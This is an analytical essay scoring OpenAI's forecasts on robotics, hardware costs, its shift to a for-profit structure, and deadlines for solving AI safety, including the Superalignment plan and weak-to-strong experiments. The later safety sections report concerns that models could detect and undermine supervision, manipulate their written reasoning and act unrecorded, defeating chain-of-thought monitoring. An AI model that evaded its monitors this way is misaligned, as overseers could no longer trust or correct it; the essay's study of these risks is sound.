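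Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. The team had thought it could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". He now believed that pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge amount of existing data, made models smarter at a hundredth of the cost. For robots, that would probably require powerful video models, which need far more compute than text models and might run too slowly to control a hand. He still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued, but OpenAI's goal was AGI.

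The company's statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* instead emphasized faster progress from other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's output. VentureBeat also suggested a financial motive, since robotics is expensive and OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3.

OpenAI said that the team had moved to other projects, but it did not name the projects or say what happened to the computers. Some of the team may have moved to Codex, a model that writes computer code. Eight of the 18 people who wrote the Rubik's cube paper, including Zaremba, also co-wrote OpenAI's July 2021 paper on Codex.

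Altman later explained in an interview that "we started robots too early" and said OpenAI had always planned to return to robotics, according to MSPoweruser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*.

### Robotics in 2026

OpenAI began rebuilding a robotics team in 2024. By 19 September 2026 it was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, according to *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Some of the jobs were to design the company's own motors and gears. Others were to run a large site that collects data from real robots, which the first team had lacked.

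In October Altman said that OpenAI was building a humanoid robot and that its "brain" was harder to make than its body (Parvez, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, 2026). He also gave a new date, hinting at a demonstration in 2027 (*OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027*, 2026).

A month later OpenAI disbanded its robotics team for the second time, though it was not giving up on robots. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported that the researchers had joined other teams as the company's general-purpose models started controlling robots. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) linked the change to tests of GPT-6 Astra in simulation. Given the experience of 2017, success in simulation is a weak basis for predicting when a real robot will work.

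Tasks involving physical contact were still difficult. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 did well on coarse tasks but succeeded only 10% of the time on a puzzle that required precise contact and controlled force. This result covers one model on one task, so it isn't a success rate for robots in general. Specialised systems had become much quicker to build. Bob McGrew, a co-author of the Rubik's cube paper who later led research at OpenAI, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that companies such as Physical Intelligence could tackle laundry folding in months instead of years.

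Robots have worked reliably for decades at fixed tasks in controlled places such as factories. Sutskever's standard was cooking or cleaning in any house, which is much harder. Altman's remark about the brain implies that OpenAI had not met that standard more than six years after the deadline.

### Musk's dates for self-driving cars

Musk, who received Sutskever's predictions, was making similar ones about Tesla's cars. In May 2019, Brooks quoted a journalist's list of them in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. From 2015 to 2019, Musk kept predicting that full autonomy was one or two years away. In 2015 he predicted "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that people would be able to sleep safely in their cars in about two years. In April 2019 he predicted that there would be a million Teslas that needed no human attention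 by the following year.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who scores his own forecasts every year, correctly predicted that no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying members of the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver on 31 December 2020.

Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in every car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and by 2025 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities. Waymo did this by limiting where its cars could go. Musk had promised cars that could drive anywhere, which is harder for much the same reason that making a robot work in any house is hard.

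### Whether the hand taught OpenAI about scale

One defence of the robot hand is that OpenAI learned the value of scale from it, even though the project missed its predicted dates. Some evidence supports this. In the 2018 experiments, training on eight times as much hardware reached the same level of skill about 5.5 times faster, and the best Rubik's cube results came from the longest and largest runs. Zaremba said he had no regrets and that the work had produced "plenty of insights for other projects".

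But OpenAI would probably have shifted to large-scale compute without the robot hand, because it believed in scale before the hand could do anything. In the same June 2017 email that promised the three tricks, Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Zaremba associated the lesson about scale with Dota, where he said existing methods had worked surprisingly well at the right scale. The hand team also adopted the training system built for Dota, in place of the algorithm Sutskever had named in his promise.

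The finished demonstration also did not bring in the first major funding. Brockman had hoped in 2017 that a robot hand would transform fundraising, but Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in July 2019, three months before the hand solved the cube.

Zaremba's lesson from robotics was more about the limits of scale, because 13,000 years of simulated practice had not made up for the lack of real-world data. OpenAI could have drawn a similar conclusion from its language models, which were improving quickly with training on existing text.

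OpenAI's decision to stop working on robotics may have helped the field. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) suggested that work on language and code might produce more capable systems that OpenAI could later apply to robots. Five years later, the company was trying to do this.

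## The prediction that AGI would cost under $10 billion in hardware

Sutskever's dates for robotics, theorems and chatbots all depended on his forecast that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for four to five years. The July 2017 memo also said that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

He expected the speedup to come from parallel computing rather than from smaller transistors or faster clocks, the usual sources of progress in chips. He argued that a neural network's calculations can run side by side, as in a brain, and that companies were building highly parallel chips to take advantage of this. Researchers had also just learned to link many GPUs for a single experiment. A team at Facebook had spread the training of an ImageNet model over 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency.

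Sutskever's argument that faster chips would lead to AGI relied on his rule that breakthroughs come from training runs of seven to ten days, since a faster computer lets researchers try a larger model in that time. He compared slow computers to a particle accelerator too small to reveal how the universe works. The visible part of the memo contains no calculation for the $10 billion figure.

### How much faster chips became

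Tenfold growth for four years multiplies speed by 10⁴, or 10,000. A fifth year makes it 100,000.

Real chips improved far more slowly. In *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, studied 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. It found that their speed doubled every 2.3 years and their speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Doubling every 2.3 years makes chips about 4.5 times faster over five years (2^(5/2.3)).

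Those figures are for calculations with 32-bit numbers, and they leave out one sudden jump of the kind Sutskever had in mind. In 2017 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Epoch AI estimates that tensor cores and a switch to less precise 16-bit numbers together made chips roughly ten times faster at AI work. Including all of that gain would bring the five-year total to about 45-fold, still some 2,200 times short of the forecast. Sutskever was right that parallel hardware would bring a large gain, but he expected one of that size every year and it happened only once.

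Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that studies like Epoch AI's understate progress by separating tensor cores from the main trend. With tensor cores included, they found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chip rose by 69% a year from 2007 to 2025. Launch prices rose by 23% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only about 37%. Even these higher estimates are far below tenfold annual growth, which would be 900% a year.

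Comparing two actual chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much. At Sutskever's rate, a 200-fold gain would have taken two years and four months.

### Why training runs grew faster than chips

The forecast was more accurate about the compute (computing power) companies used to train a single model. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or about tenfold a year. Better chips explained part of this growth, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Sutskever may have had this trend in mind when he wrote the memo, although he attributed the coming speedup to new hardware and did not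 mention higher spending.

Growth in compute that depends on rising spending eventually becomes too expensive. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. With speed per dollar rising 1.39-fold a year, tenfold annual growth in compute requires spending to rise 7.2-fold a year. If the hardware for one run cost $5 million in 2018, it would have cost about $13 billion by 2022, more than the memo's whole budget for AGI.

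Growth in training compute did slow down. A LessWrong post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. That method compares only the largest runs, so a single exceptional run in 2017 can make the following years look flat. Broader samples show slower but steady growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that training compute doubled every four to nine months in the deep learning era, and Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that it grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024.

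The table applies these average rates to the length of Sutskever's forecast.

| Measure | Growth per year | Over four years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's forecast | 10× | 10,000× | 100,000× |
| Chip speed, 32-bit numbers | 1.35× | 3.3× | 4.5× |
| Chip speed per dollar | 1.39× | 3.7× | 5.2× |
| Nvidia's best data-centre chip, 16-bit numbers | 1.69× | 8.1× | 14× |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4–5× | 260–630× | 1,000–3,100× |

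Training runs therefore achieved at least three of the five tenfold increases that Sutskever expected, while chips achieved about one at best. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that compute for the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Sutskever had expected growth on that scale within four years, but it took about six. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year over this period, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth.

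Companies also trained for longer than the memo's rule of seven to ten days. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the longest runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029. That implies runs of roughly four months in 2026. The rule may still describe how researchers work, since they test ideas in smaller experiments before committing to a long run. Epoch AI finds that final training runs use only a small fraction of companies' research and development compute.

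### Ten billion dollars against actual spending

OpenAI's total spending on compute has passed $10 billion. Brockman testified in May 2026 that the company spent about $30 million on compute in 2017 and would spend $50 billion in 2026, nearly 1,700 times as much, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US50 billion spending on computing power this year Brockman says* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the $50 billion as a commitment and as roughly triple the 2025 figure, so OpenAI probably spent more than the memo's budget in 2025 alone. The Standard also cites an unnamed source for a target of about $600 billion through 2030. Anthropic, a smaller spender, paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

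Sutskever was estimating the price of machines for building AGI, so these totals are not quite comparable with his figure. OpenAI has rented most of its compute and uses a good deal of it to serve customers. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on running its models for users and $1 billion on research compute.

A narrower test is the cost of the chips for one very large training run. The largest known run by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a model from Musk's AI company, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it reaches a third of that speed in practice and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the number of chips needed is

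5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 175,000.

At the 2025 price of about $26,000 each, the chips for this run would cost $4.6 billion, which is within Sutskever's budget. Servers, networks and buildings would add to the cost.

A $10 billion budget looks much too small if it has to cover all the hardware a leading company needs for experiments, failed attempts and customers. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and puts OpenAI's 2025 usage at about 1.9 gigawatts. Data centres with that capacity would cost about $72 billion at the same price per gigawatt.

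Nobody can yet check the prediction against the actual cost of AGI, because the line has become unclear and people dispute whether AGI exists. In *An Alien Mind*, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that machine intelligence was "starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways", but also that the two are not directly comparable. He listed a "personal AGI" for everyone as something OpenAI still wants to deliver. If the models of 2026 count as AGI, Sutskever's figure was defensible for the final training run but far too low for the whole effort. If they don't, the final cost is still unknown.

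### From 5,000 GPUs to a for-profit company

The memo's most immediate request was to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of at most about $2,700 per extra GPU. Sutskever wanted OpenAI alone to have a chip design from Cerebras, a startup. He considered the design far ahead of Google's next one, and his idea for getting it involved OpenAI's legal structure.

The next day, OpenAI's leaders discussed merging with Cerebras when Brockman met Musk. According to Brockman's notes, they then discussed OpenAI's own structure, "independent of cerebras". Musk thought that being a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit for both AI research and hardware from 2018, and possibly a government project later. OpenAI never merged with Cerebras, but the need for better hardware had become one of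 the reasons to form a company that could take investment.

Serious negotiations began after the Dota victory in August. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose. Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had been afraid to raise their concerns earlier, and that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two to three years had been driving their decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

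In this case, the belief that AGI was approaching probably did affect a decision. Sutskever and Brockman turned down their largest donor's terms because of what he might do with AGI if it were built. They would have had much less reason to do so if they had expected AGI to take fifty years.

The money problem then got worse. OpenAI's lawyer told jurors at the 2026 trial that Musk had halted donations of $5 million a quarter during the talks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to work there. OpenAI also considered selling a cryptocurrency token to the public, but Musk refused to support this.

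The nonprofit's donations could not have paid for the plan in the memo. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that Musk gave under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. Together, these donations come to a little over 1% of $10 billion.

Brockman told Musk in a January 2018 email that the people he and Sutskever had persuaded that AGI could arrive within ten years were much keener to invest than to donate. Brockman wanted OpenAI to build its own AI chips and a "massive AI data center" within three years. He also planned for 300 staff by the end of 2019, whereas Sutskever had wanted 200 by January 2020. In the same email, he said that OpenAI was on course to solve AI safety in broad strokes and that he still hoped to keep it a nonprofit if possible.

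Musk resigned as co-chair the next month. On 17 December 2018, Altman told him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Nine days later, Musk replied that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, which limited how much investors could earn and remained under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July. Altman later told a colleague of Musk's that OpenAI had seen no alternative, given how much capital it needed. OpenAI completed another restructuring in October 2025, which ended the nonprofit board's sole control of the business.

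### What witnesses said at the 2026 trial

Several of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit over these changes. Musk asked the court to reverse the restructuring and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued after the three-year limit, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The judge agreed and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, or whether its need for compute justified becoming a business.

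Sutskever testified that progress in AI requires "a big computer" because the brain is one, with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he traced the discussion of a for-profit to the Dota victory. Altman likewise recalled Musk pressing for far more capital immediately after the match. Brockman's notes show that the discussion had begun a month earlier, the day after the memo, though the victory probably made it more urgent.

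OpenAI told Microsoft that it needed more data and more computers, and that its systems would become far more powerful with them, according to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. He said most people at Microsoft were very sceptical. O'Brien's report includes no date for AGI.

Musk's lawyers offered personal gain as another explanation for the change of structure. They questioned Brockman about a 2017 journal entry in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" His stake had since grown to almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The admission about financial returns in the September 2017 email also supports this explanation. But a wish to get rich can coexist with a need for capital, and the emails about GPUs show that the need was real.

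Pachocki put more weight on experiments in a recollection published four months after the trial. He wrote that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of compute around 2017, after several projects had improved consistently as they grew. He named self-play (in which a system trains against itself, as the Dota bot did), robotics and an early language model. OpenAI then looked for much more compute than it had planned and concentrated on a few directions that could use it.

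This is a company executive's account of his own company's foresight, but emails from the time support it. In February 2016, Sutskever wrote that massive computer clusters were less important than the ideas of top people. By 12 June 2017, a month before the memo, he was telling Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months for the Dota experiments. The results had changed his mind before he wrote down the tenfold forecast, so the forecast probably did not cause the shift to larger-scale computing.

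### Whether only the cost was wrong

Sutskever's defenders could say that he was right about the direction and only underestimated the cost. He predicted that AI would improve as researchers used more hardware and that OpenAI's spending on it would have to grow exponentially, and both happened. These predictions were risky in 2017, as the doubts at Microsoft show.

The defence is weaker for the figures. Suppose OpenAI had spent the $10 billion in July 2022, and hardware had by then become 100,000 times faster for the same price. In reality, speed per dollar had risen about fivefold, or about fiftyfold with the full gain from tensor cores, so the computing that Sutskever's budget was supposed to buy would have cost between $20 trillion and $190 trillion. OpenAI's 2018 analysis put the world's spending on hardware at $1 trillion a year.

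On that reading, Sutskever was far too optimistic about the price of computing but allowed for vastly more computing than anyone has used since. AI reached three of his four milestones with a tiny fraction of that amount. The two errors partly cancel out, so $10 billion looks more accurate than the reasoning behind it. But he may have arrived at $10 billion some other way, since the memo doesn't connect that figure to the speedup or specify when OpenAI would buy the machines.

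The low estimate probably made little difference to OpenAI's choice of structure. Even $10 billion was far beyond what donors would give, and a more accurate forecast of chip speeds would have strengthened the case for outside investors. OpenAI still depends on them. It spent about $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of about $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). In November 2026 it reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), more than Sutskever had expected all the hardware for AGI to cost.

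## Deadlines for solving AI safety, 2018 and 2023

OpenAI's leaders have twice given a timeline for solving AI safety. On 31 January 2018, Brockman told Musk in a private email, which OpenAI later released, that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. In July 2023, the company publicly announced a new team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

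### Two safety researchers and a three-year claim

Brockman did not explain how he arrived at three years. Musk had written earlier that day that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure", and Brockman replied by arguing that OpenAI should expand. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and said that keeping it would take increasing effort on safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." A lead in safety was a good selling point with Musk, who had dismissed other institutions' safety work as a fig leaf.

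In July 2017 the team behind the claim consisted of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of OpenAI's roughly 55 staff. Amodei told Robert Wiblin in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) that a third researcher would join within weeks. He and Christiano had co-written a paper on how machine learning systems can act dangerously without their designers intending it. They had also just published, with colleagues at DeepMind, an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a "reward model" learns from people's choices which outputs they prefer, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

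Amodei was fairly hopeful too. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AGI came closer, but he still saw safety research as a sensible precaution, like installing a fire alarm. He told Wiblin that self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade and needed to be 99.999% safe, which means cutting failures a hundredfold. If AGI is similar, a solution "in broad strokes" could leave most of the work undone.

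The three years ended on 31 January 2021. A month earlier, OpenAI (2020) had announced Amodei's departure. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic, and Christiano left around the same time to start the Alignment Research Center, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. OpenAI lost both members of its 2017 safety team around when Brockman had expected the problem to be largely solved.

Brockman's email was about AGI, and by that standard his claim failed. Two and a half years after the deadline, OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI and that its current techniques would not scale to one. On a generous reading, Brockman could get some credit, because RLHF later helped turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, and OpenAI had the main ingredients by early 2021.

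### The plan to automate alignment research

That admission comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Sutskever wrote with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They believed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, could arrive before 2030. RLHF depends on people judging what a model does. If a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, no one could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run, so human feedback would no longer be dependable.

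Their four-step plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and have it do most of the remaining work.

1. Train the automated researcher. Other AI systems would help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to judge alone, and the team would study how a model extends what it learned from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
2. Validate it. Software would search automatically for bad behaviour, and also for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
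3. Stress-test the whole process. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds.
4. Scale up. With vast amounts of compute, the automated researcher would help to align more capable systems, one generation after another.

Getting AI to do alignment research was already one of three pillars of Leike's approach at OpenAI, and most of his previous team joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The changes were a deadline, a promise of compute and Sutskever as co-leader.

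Leike and Sutskever called their four-year deadline "an incredibly ambitious goal" and said "we're not guaranteed to succeed", though they were optimistic that a concerted effort could solve the problem. In a footnote, they warned that some of their assumptions might break down, including that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. The four years were therefore mainly a target. Their optimism was a kind of forecast, but they gave no probability, so it can't be scored.

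The target is easier to judge than Brockman's claim because OpenAI wrote in another footnote that solving the problem includes providing evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI therefore can't declare success by itself in July 2027. If it fell short of very high confidence, it hoped that its findings would at least help others to plan.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

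The team's main experiment tested the first step. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, but no such systems existed to practise on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

They first trained the small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making mistakes along the way, and the large model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision. They scored the result as

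performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover nothing.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much compute as training the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, as reward models do.

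| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | With the best methods tested |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About half with GPT-4 as the student, but about 25% with the weakest supervisor | Nearly 80%, even with the weakest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting preferences | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more |

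The large improvement on language questions came from changing the training to reinforce the student model's confident answers, even when they differed from the supervisor's. Without that change, students copied some of their supervisors' errors.

Surprisingly, a student model can outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores one explanation, that the two models have different knowledge. A student that scores 60% by itself can then reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%.

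The weakest result was on reward modelling, the task that matters most for alignment because companies use reward models to shape their models' behaviour. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also tested the idea behind the plan's fourth step, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. This worked well for chess, helped only a little on language questions and made no difference to reward modelling.

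Burns and colleagues themselves gave two reasons why the true picture may be worse than these figures suggest. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could easily learn to repeat human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had little practice at imitating small models. Second, GPT-4 had read plenty of human writing on subjects like those in the tests, so the right answers were probably easy to draw out, but nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for a model to read.

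The paper was a good start on a problem that researchers had mostly studied in theory, and its authors described their methods as proofs of concept. Others took up the work, and two years later *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still used the same three-model set-up and score.

### The compute that never arrived

OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment. The promise covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it acquired later. Many people missed this, including the South China Morning Post, which reported that the mission would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

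Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% of OpenAI's computing power in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the promised amount in the last year.

These readings imply very different amounts of compute, but all of them are small compared with OpenAI's growth. Suppose its capacity tripled every year, as its spending on compute roughly did between 2025 and 2026. If the first year's capacity is 1, the four-year total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40. A fifth of the first year's capacity, repeated for four years, is 0.8, or 2% of the total. At 5% of the first year's capacity per year, the share is 0.5%.

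Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team's share of the ordinary quarterly budget fell far short of even a modest reading of the promise, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. One source said the lack of compute stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would make it harder to blame on the boardroom fight.

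In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. The company disbanded their team ten months into its four-year schedule and moved the remaining 25 or so people to other work. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They mostly emphasized rigorous testing, whereas Superalignment had mainly worked on methods for systems that did not exist yet.

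That summer, five American senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked how it would dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research and, if it would not, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would uphold its promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

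Altman was partly right, because the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. But it reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current products, misuse and bias as separate work. In Altman's version, all of this work could count towards the 20%. The promise also ran until July 2027 without a schedule, so OpenAI could disappoint the team in 2024 without strictly breaking the promise.

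### Who took over the work

No single team took over the whole task. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of research on the risks of more powerful models, but he left within three months. That August, Fortune (2024) listed him among the departing safety researchers, along with Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper. At least five of that paper's twelve authors had left by then.

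Oversight went to a new safety committee of OpenAI's board. Altman was one of its leaders at first, which led to complaints that the company was policing itself, and he stepped down in September 2024 (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024). The committee supervises safety practices and does not do alignment research. A later team called Mission Alignment had the broader job of making sure OpenAI's work benefits humanity. It had seven members and lasted 16 months, until February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026).

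The research moved closer to the development of new models. In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that progress on alignment had generally been tied to overall progress in AI. He described two main ways of training models to behave well. One rewards the model for good conduct, usually as judged by another AI, while it learns to complete tasks. This works well on average but can fail in situations unlike those in training. The other first trains the model on examples of good behaviour, but intensive training afterwards can teach it to bend the principles behind those examples to reach a goal.

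OpenAI's main method for checking the results has been chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

OpenAI is still pursuing Superalignment's central idea, although the team no longer exists. Pachocki's first priority for the company is to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work through the alignment problem.

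### Ten months before the deadline

Pachocki's essay appeared ten months before the four years were due to end. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This judgement is about how fast companies can safely go, and it is compatible with real progress. He considered GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if existing methods can't support full speed with the systems of 2026, they are a long way from solving the problem for superintelligence.

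He was especially worried about monitoring. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He hoped that researchers could find ways around these problems, partly by looking directly at the models' internal activity. He also wrote that there was no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and that people were unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. The weak-to-strong experiment had begun to study how models generalise.

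That month, OpenAI also said in a separate post that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself and remains aligned (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Brockman was more optimistic the same month in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He saw a clear path to better monitoring, but said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck" in development. More than eight years earlier, he had expected to have solved safety in broad strokes by 2021.

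In the same month, Christiano returned to OpenAI as a member of its foundation's board and safety committee. In a statement published by the OpenAI Foundation, he said alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and anyone claiming to have solved alignment would have to convince experts like him.

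Superalignment's deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI has not missed it yet. AI could still speed up alignment research enough to meet it, as the plan intended. But OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, eight months after that deadline.

### Whether the deadline did more good than harm

The short deadline plausibly attracted people and money. Sutskever made alignment his main research focus, researchers from other parts of OpenAI joined, and OpenAI used the announcement to urge machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. Even a sceptic writing in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* welcomed the announcement as a "real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

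Much of the expected research capacity never materialised. Part of the team was the old alignment group under a new name, and the team had only about 25 people when it closed. The grants and the published experiment probably had a more lasting effect, because outside researchers could build on them. The deadline's own effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI announced it together with the compute and Sutskever's new role, either of which might have attracted researchers without it.

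One sceptic countered that the deadline made a risky plan look safe, and could not see how the plan made the hard parts of alignment any easier. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, wanted the company to stop development. Their worry is that if people can't yet tell whether an AI system is trustworthy, they can't safely rely on one to solve that problem.

Leike and Sutskever had a partial answer. Their automated researcher would be only about as capable as a person, so people could still check its work before using it on anything smarter. The second and third steps of their plan were meant to provide that checking. This depends on good checks, but Pachocki suggests in his essay that one of the most important is weakening as models improve.

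It is less clear that the plan reassured anyone whose decisions mattered. OpenAI was frank in its announcement about the danger and the chance of failure, and no released document shows that it launched a product sooner because it expected Superalignment to succeed. The press sometimes made the work sound more complete than it was. Kahn described the December 2023 experiment as successfully getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, although the experiment measured only how accurately the stronger model answered.

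The refused GPU requests suggest that the four-year target had little influence inside OpenAI. Managers did not treat it as a reason to give the team the computing power it had been promised.

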